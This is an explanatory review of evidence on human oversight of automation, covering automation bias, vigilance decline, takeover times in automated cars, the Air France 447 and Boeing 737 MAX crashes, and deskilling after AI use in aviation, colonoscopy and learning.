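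In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to answer the question. In those rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds with advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include many rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds with wrong AI advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%.

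The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so the public's errors are weak evidence of bias. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that something else also protected the cadets. The researchers suspect it was their training in decision-making and AI, but the experiment did not test this. Another difference is that the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

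Kahn and colleagues also counted rejections of correct AI advice, and found them in about 45% of rounds in both groups. They concluded that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, and keeping an answer that the AI has confirmed is not a rejection. They describe the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it has 1,592 rounds, which is more than the expected total with AI advice. Each of the 702 people had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so there would have been about 1,560 such rounds in total.

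The human analyst changed people's minds almost as often as the AI did. Cadets switched in 6.1% of rounds after advice from the analyst and 6.5% after advice from the AI. For the public, the rates were 11.1% and 12.1%. Some of what researchers label automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI's risks, cites an experiment on checking an AI's work as evidence of automation bias. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors. Each worker checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong. Half the workers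 only had to mark wrong figures, while the others also had to enter the correct ones.

Workers who had to enter a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They let more errors through, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. In signal detection terms, the extra work raised their threshold for marking a figure as wrong without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

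Attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than age, sex or any of the changes to the task. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. Their scepticism was an advantage in this test because most of the seven figures that counted were wrong. With a tool that made one mistake in fifty, the same scepticism could do more harm than good. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the errors the supposed AI caused.

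### Too little reliance

Radiologists can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. They saw the X-rays alone or with an AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the AI's predictions did not.

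The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but less than its accuracy justified. That mistake alone should still have left them better off, because even a small step towards better information helps. Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to a second mistake, which was that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

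In the target example, an operator who thinks they see a target raises its probability from 20% to 50%. If the machine then flags the object on unrelated evidence, the probability rises to 90%. But if both reacted to the same shadow, and the operator noticed nothing the machine hadn't already accounted for, the correct figure is 69%, and an operator who counts the shadow twice and arrives at 90% is far too confident.

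In the experiment, the AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They also improved diagnoses by radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and worsened diagnoses by those who were confident.

Radiologists followed wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and undervalued good ones in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The difference could come from the tasks, since the first experiment showed a suggested category and the second showed a probability. But one habit could also produce both results. Someone who moves halfway towards every suggestion moves too far towards bad ones and not far enough towards good ones. Raising or lowering that person's general trust in AI would reduce one error but increase the other.

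False alarms can teach people to ignore warnings, which engineers call the cry-wolf effect. If only 1% of objects are targets, the machine from the earlier example raises 108 flags per 1,000 objects, and 99 of them are false. An operator who ignores every flag will still classify 99% of the objects correctly, so their daily experience will seem to confirm that the warnings are useless. They will also miss all ten targets, nine of which the machine had flagged. Ignoring the flags is the better policy if a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, but the operator should act on every flag if a miss is a hundred times as bad.

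People may also react to a machine's errors more strongly than they should. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall. Warnings that people dismiss still take time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time in the British mammography study was 25 seconds for cases without prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more prompts.

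People can also be right to resist a machine's advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there use a risk score computed from public records to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores, and the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right.

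This is evidence that the screeners were sensitive to whether a score was right, because a general distrust of the software would have affected right and wrong scores alike. It also comes from real decisions they made in their ordinary work. The screeners had information from the caller, which the software fault could not affect.

### What predicts the error

The effort of checking matters in most of these experiments. A countdown made pathologists rely more on the AI, and online workers reported fewer errors when each report meant extra work. The kind of error also matters. Beck and colleagues' workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, which they could see by comparing two numbers, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Catching the second kind takes knowledge as well as effort. A bonus for the most accurate workers made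 no difference, perhaps because they did not lack motivation.

Expertise helps because it gives people a judgement of their own to compare with the machine's. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without an AI. The AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel, on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The pathologists with more years of practice also relied less on the AI.

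The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the studies that did find the bias used online workers, who had no stake in the result and good reason to finish quickly. Experiments on such workers may therefore overstate how often professionals defer to a machine. But professionals can be misled too, as were the pilots who shut down a healthy engine and the very experienced radiologists who misrated more than half the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

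Knowing about AI is a different kind of expertise, and people with a little of it may be more prone to automation bias than people with none. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on the same aircraft task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

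How well tested a machine is said to be can also affect whether people follow its advice. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The public changed their answer at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate, but it would make them easier to mislead with a false description.

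When a machine reports low confidence, it can help people correct an error. The British mammography study included a healthy woman whose images the AI had marked in three places, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked an area for recall when they worked alone, but only two did so after seeing the AI's marks. The low scores may have reassured them. AI models that write their advice as prose may give no such signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

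Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who felt confident after seeing its estimate had relied on it more. An operator's confidence may therefore come from the machine's advice rather than from their own judgement.

The evidence on accountability is more limited. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That comparison cannot show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

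Accountability can also make people more likely to follow a machine's advice, if they have to justify disagreeing with it but not agreeing. For example, the screeners in Allegheny County could be required to get a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation. They still overrode wrong scores more often than right ones.

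## Watching for failures and taking over in time

The operator of an autopilot or a self-steering car has to notice when the system can no longer handle the situation and then take control, sometimes within seconds. Unlike the user of a decision aid, this operator usually has no specific case to decide. They have real authority only if they are still watching when the failure comes and can complete the takeover, the transfer of control from machine to person, before harm occurs.

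### How attention declines

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. Systematic research on it began in 1943, when the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched.

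Mackworth imitated their work in what he called the Clock Test. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a pointer that moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report this signal.

Participants missed more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance did not recover during a two-hour session. Shalev calls the decline drastic, while the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a drop of about 10%, followed by a slower decline. Later experiments with many other tasks found that at least half of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes and that it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, which is still early in a pilot's night flight across an ocean.

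A half-hour break restored performance completely, and a telephone message encouraging participants to try harder also did so for a time. Participants who expected more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a "danger zone" did no better, even though they had a reason to concentrate. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the benefit of the phone call to the interruption rather than the message, since urging people to be attentive had no effect.

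Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines over time. In signal detection theory, an observer may become less sensitive to signals or may raise the threshold for reporting them. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a higher threshold and no loss of sensitivity, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A third explanation from the same year is that people stop looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so both hits and false alarms fall, and the data resemble a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies using a finer method consistently link the decline to a higher threshold and to lapses of attention, but not consistently to lower sensitivity.

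A higher threshold can be a reasonable response to rare targets, because nearly every doubtful event is then harmless and the observer should ignore more of them. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 2.56, the same as the target-finding machine in the earlier example, and a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. With the threshold that minimises harm, this observer catches 77% of targets if one event in five is a target, 30% if one in 100 is, and 8% if one in 1,000 is, with the same eyesight and effort in each case.

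If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the same observer should catch about 65% of the one-in-1,000 targets. But an operator who has never seen the machine fail has little sense of how often it does. In the experiments that the National Academies reviewed, people trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people trained with rare ones, however often signals appeared in the test.

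The Clock Test is much simpler than a cockpit or a control room. Some experiments with six to 36 sources of signals found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed signals throughout. Another experiment, with three displays, found a decline from the first signal. So the half-hour figure is a poor guide to when a particular operator will start to miss signals.

### When the operator has other work

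Many operators watch a machine while doing something else. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

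The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures. The researchers called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

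The second result is hard to explain by boredom alone, because people with nothing else to do should have been more bored. Competition for attention explains it better. Participants who also have to steer and manage fuel must take attention away from those tasks to check the gauges, and they have little reason to keep checking a routine that behaves the same way every time. They had more reason to check the routine that alternated between good and bad periods, but designers would not make a machine periodically less reliable just to keep its operator alert.

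Looking less often at a machine that rarely fails can also be sensible. If a fault appears once in 1,000 hours and the operator must catch it within ten seconds, they have to look at least 360 times an hour, or 360,000 times for each fault. Hardly anyone with other duties would keep that up, so a job that depends on it will fail even with conscientious operators.

Drivers follow the same pattern with partial automation, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a trial of such a system. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The trial was small, and its participants knew that cameras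 were recording them, which would tend to make them more careful than usual.

In a 2024 study from the same institute, 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The warnings depended on whether the driver applied force to the steering wheel, so a driver could get one while watching the road or avoid one while thinking about something else. Camera-based monitoring measures attention more directly.

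### Who must watch and who must be ready

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, partial automation, the driver must watch the road the whole time and may get no warning before the car makes a mistake. The same was true of the safety driver in the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

At level 3, the car monitors the road under certain conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The person may look away but must be ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car must reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, so nobody inside needs to be ready to take over.

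Level 3 driving automation frees drivers from watching the road constantly, but they know less about the traffic when they take over. Whether they can prevent a crash depends on how early the system alerts them to take over.

### The time a takeover needs

A takeover has six steps. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, look at the road, understand the situation, choose a response, act, and stabilise the car. These steps can overlap, but if each waits for the one before, the takeover succeeds only if

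t(notice) + t(look) + t(understand) + t(choose) + t(act) + t(stabilise) < T,

where T is the time from the first warning to the harm.

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h, or about 31 metres a second, towards a stopped lorry. The driver is reading when the warning sounds, and then brakes to a halt. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Time used | Distance covered by the end of the step |
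|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Look up at the road | 1.0 s | 46 m |
| Understand that the lorry is not moving | 1.5 s | 92 m |
| Choose to brake | 0.5 s | 107 m |
| Move a foot to the pedal | 0.5 s | 122 m |
| Brake to a stop | 2.2 s | 189 m |

Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in 4.4 seconds. The table lists this as 2.2 seconds because the car travels 67 metres while braking, a distance it would cover in 2.2 seconds at its original speed. The whole takeover therefore requires 6.2 seconds of warning.

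A three-second warning comes when the lorry is 92 metres away, and the car hits it at full speed just as the driver realises that the lorry is not moving. A ten-second warning comes at 306 metres, and the car stops with 117 metres to spare.

With the short warning, even a driver watching the road would have only 0.8 seconds to start braking. Steering into the next lane may take less room than braking, but the driver must first know whether that lane is free.

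Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when the car prompted them. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and about 6 seconds for drivers who had been reading a newspaper. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds after monitoring and about 21 seconds after reading. At 110 km/h, a car travels almost 800 metres in 26 seconds.

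Eriksson and Stanton's experiment involved no emergency, so some drivers probably took their time. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared average times across 129 studies and found that people respond faster when the situation is more urgent and more slowly when they are holding a device such as a phone. The slowest times in the experiment therefore don't predict how long people would take with a lorry ahead. But we can't tell from an average of urgent experiments how many drivers would be too late.

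For example, suppose that drivers take a median of 4 seconds to start braking and that the times follow a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of slow responses, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. A ten-second warning leaves 7.8 seconds before the driver has to brake. That is well above the mean response time of about 4.5 seconds, but about 9% of drivers would take longer. A driver who starts to brake after nine seconds hits the lorry at 81 km/h. To reduce failures to one driver in 1,000, the car would have to give about 21 seconds of warning, which means detecting the problem 640 metres ahead.

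Many experiments stop timing a takeover when the driver touches the wheel or a pedal, but the driver may not yet know what is happening around the car. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, is perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

A driver can see a van in the mirror at a glance. They need a second or longer look to tell that it is closing fast, and they must also know their own speed to predict whether it will be alongside in three seconds. They must do the same for the car ahead and for traffic on the other side. Someone who has been driving has built up this knowledge over the past minute and only has to update it, while someone who has been reading has to start from nothing. If the automation has failed, they must also work out what it was doing and which of its functions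 still work.

Pilots at cruising altitude usually have more time than drivers, since there is nothing nearby to hit. They also have more to understand.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. About ten minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the computers were receiving conflicting speeds. The two copilots had to fly by hand without knowing how fast they were going.

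According to the 2012 final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the safety assessment had expected a crew that lost its airspeed readings to steady the aircraft, quickly recognise the loss, and apply a procedure that tells them what pitch and thrust to set. On that assumption, the assessment had classified a total loss of airspeed information as a "major" failure, well below "catastrophic".

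The crew immediately noticed the autopilot warning but not the faulty speeds, which were much less conspicuous. The copilot who was flying said he had the controls and abruptly pulled the nose up. The BEA attributes the force of his reaction to surprise and a lack of practice in manual flying at high altitude. It could not establish why he kept pulling. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said they had lost the speeds. The crew then had part of the diagnosis, but neither of them called for the procedure.

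The display gave them little help. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent and had changed how the controls worked, which removed the protection that normally prevents a stall. The messages listed consequences of the inconsistency, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but did not mention the inconsistency itself. They also gave a maximum speed without a minimum, so a pilot reading them could conclude that the main danger was flying too fast. While reading them out, the second copilot did not at first notice that the aircraft was climbing.

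The aircraft lost speed in the climb, and 46 seconds after the disconnection a stall warning began. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, had reappeared and was indicating that the nose should go up. The BEA thinks the copilot who was flying probably followed it.

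The warning was also misleading when it stopped. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the warning, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning returned. A crew who did not know this rule could easily take the warning to mean that lowering the nose was a mistake.

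The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft was still near 35,000 feet, close to where he had left it, but was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. He could read the same instruments as the copilots, but he had not seen the climb that led to the stall. He would have had to ask the copilots about it, and there was no time. They told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. The recording ended less than three minutes after his return, and everyone on board died.

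The engines and control surfaces responded to the pilots' inputs throughout. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the crew had causal power, at least until the stall became too deep to escape, but lacked epistemic access. The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, but by then the crew had stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall.

The BEA's review of earlier incidents suggests that the problem extended beyond these two pilots. Crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for it, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Those crews survived, so any explanation of the crash must also include the copilot's sustained nose-up commands. But the earlier incidents show that the safety assessment relied on a response that crews did not reliably give. Neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or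 manual handling at high altitude, and long reliance on automation can also weaken flying skills.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Air France 447 the automation disconnected and left the crew to fly. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were already flying by hand, but an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down against their efforts. Boeing had added MCAS because the model's larger engines tended to push the nose up at steep angles. When a sensor showed that the wing's angle to the air was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

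According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which drew on preliminary accident reports, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight on 29 October 2018. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected it with switches on the control wheel, but about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew fully countered every push except the last few, which they corrected only in part, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

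On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. They countered several pushes before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the failure immediately, but this crew worked out how to stop it by experiment, after several attempts.

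On 10 March 2019 the captain's sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other. After MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. That was the correct procedure, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the data suggest that the electric trim was on again. The crew made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

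Boeing had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Its pilots tested the event in a simulator, but the test reproduced the movement of the stabiliser without the sensor fault that could cause it, so the alerts that came with the fault were missing.

| | What Boeing's assessment assumed | What the accident crews faced |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the failure | A moving trim wheel, heavier controls and a falling nose | The same signs, plus a shaking control column that warns of a stall, and airspeeds and altitudes that disagreed |
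| Pattern | A continuous movement, which pilots would recognise as a runaway stabiliser | Pushes of about ten seconds that stopped when pilots trimmed, then started again five seconds later |
| Response | Immediate correction, then the runaway stabiliser procedure | Repeated corrections, with the procedure late on one flight that crashed and absent on the other |

The additional alerts suggested other problems. A shaking column means that the aircraft may be about to stall, and disagreeing speeds have their own checklist. The Lion Air first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, which was a reasonable way to check the instruments but took time away from finding out why the nose kept dropping. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) also found that the pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, so they could not consider it as an explanation.

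Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the condition as "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes a November 2012 email in which a Boeing employee noted the long reaction time and asked whether the risk rating should go up. CBS News reports that six internal documents recorded the result over several years, but Boeing never told its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft.

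If a test pilot takes ten seconds to respond, some airline pilots will too. A single slow response is therefore important evidence about the slower responses to expect, but it doesn't establish the average. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first used the trim switches about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move, though he may have been pulling on the column before that.

The four-second assumption affected the design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* names it as one reason Boeing rated the failure "major" rather than something more severe, and the rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements were. When Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser, it did not redo the safety assessments, according to Aviation Week's account of the committee's findings. The NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated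 the hazard in a simulator in 2016 and left the rating unchanged. Both accounts may be true if the simulator check did not lead to a new formal assessment, but in either case the tests did not include the sensor fault and its alerts.

Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong. The company had followed FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly but did not specify how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to require manufacturers of all large airliners to consider every alert that a fault could trigger, and to develop methods for testing whether pilots respond as the manufacturer expects. It also asked for displays that show crews which action to take first. The FAA had already ordered changes to Boeing's flight manual after the Lion Air crash, four months before the Ethiopian crew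 took off. The revised manual had to describe the signs of a faulty sensor and tell pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

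## How automation changes the operator's skill

The copilots of Air France 447 had to fly by hand at high altitude without having trained for it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had described this kind of problem 26 years earlier. Her examples come mostly from industrial plants, where operators watch automatic controllers and step in when something goes wrong. The argument runs as follows:

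1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to the operator. This is an empirical claim about how designers work.
2. The operator gets less practice at the automated tasks. This follows directly, unless the employer arranges practice in some other way.
3. Skills deteriorate without practice. This is an empirical claim, and much depends on which skills deteriorate and how fast.
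4. The operator has to take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than normal running does. This is also empirical, but it is likely to be true of any system that copes with normal conditions by itself.
5. The operator is therefore least practised when the task is hardest.

Operators lose more skill as automation improves, because they step in less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

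A skilled plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge expected a former expert who had only been monitoring to perform like a beginner. Such an operator could not easily tell whether the process was swinging because of a fault or because of their own corrections. She cited studies comparing experts with beginners, but none that followed experts as they lost practice.

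Automation can also prevent new operators from acquiring a skill at all. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those people's skills. Operators can also lose the knowledge they need to judge the machine's output, which matters even if nobody expects them to do the machine's work.

### What pilots forget

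In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes this experiment and examines whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly regularly.

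Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, took part in a simulator study. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off, but the group's hand-flying was still mostly good. With both systems off, the pilots strayed from seven of 48 assigned speeds while arriving at the airport, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, and the difference was not statistically significant.

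The pilots did worse when they had to work out where they were or what had failed. They made the first four errors in the table while navigating without the flight computer, and the last two after the researchers had made an instrument fail and secretly disabled the alerts.

| Error | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Did not set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two miles or more | 7 of 16 |
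| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter away from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 |
| Came close to a stall when the airspeed readings failed | 15 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong when an instrument failed. But five did not check the faulty altimeter against the others in the cockpit, which were correct, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

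Casner and colleagues had no test results from before these pilots' years with automation, so the errors do not prove that the pilots lost skill. Forgetting is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, because all 16 had trained extensively in the older method and none still practised it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the computer is doing, but the correlation may only mean that pilots who concentrate better make fewer errors.

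### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, their four clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. The clinics switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

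The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients had changed somewhat. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but their median age had fallen from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much rarer in younger people. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. However, the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the clinics had not recorded a reason for more than a third of the examinations.

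The workload had changed much more, rising from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Busy doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly and miss more, but the study had no data on how long they took.

Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest initial rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points, and the other two by about four points and one point. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, so the five women account for about two thirds of the drop.

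The colonoscopies with AI also found fewer adenomas than expected. Their detection rate was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% for the same doctors before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for it. A change in patients or workload would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill.

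If the AI did cause the drop, a change of habit is a more plausible explanation than forgetting what an adenoma looks like, because the doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and three months is a short time to lose that knowledge. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. The doctors in this study may also have searched less actively, even on days without it. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the growths they missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

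*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians. A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The confidence interval for the change from before to after excludes a drop as large as the one in the Polish study.

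The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, so any bad habit had time to fade, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where a decline might show first.

A Japanese hospital came closer to the Polish arrangement by installing AI in half its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. However, doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

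The adenoma rate may also stay stable while the kinds of growths doctors find change. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so they are hard to miss with or without AI.

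### Learning with a machine from the start

Beginners may never develop a skill if the machine does the work they would have learned from. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments in which people learned with AI and were then tested without it. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned without it. The AI did not make them significantly faster.

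How automated help affects skill depends on the kind of help. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students mathematics exercises. A standard AI tutor raised their scores on the exercises by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised exercise scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

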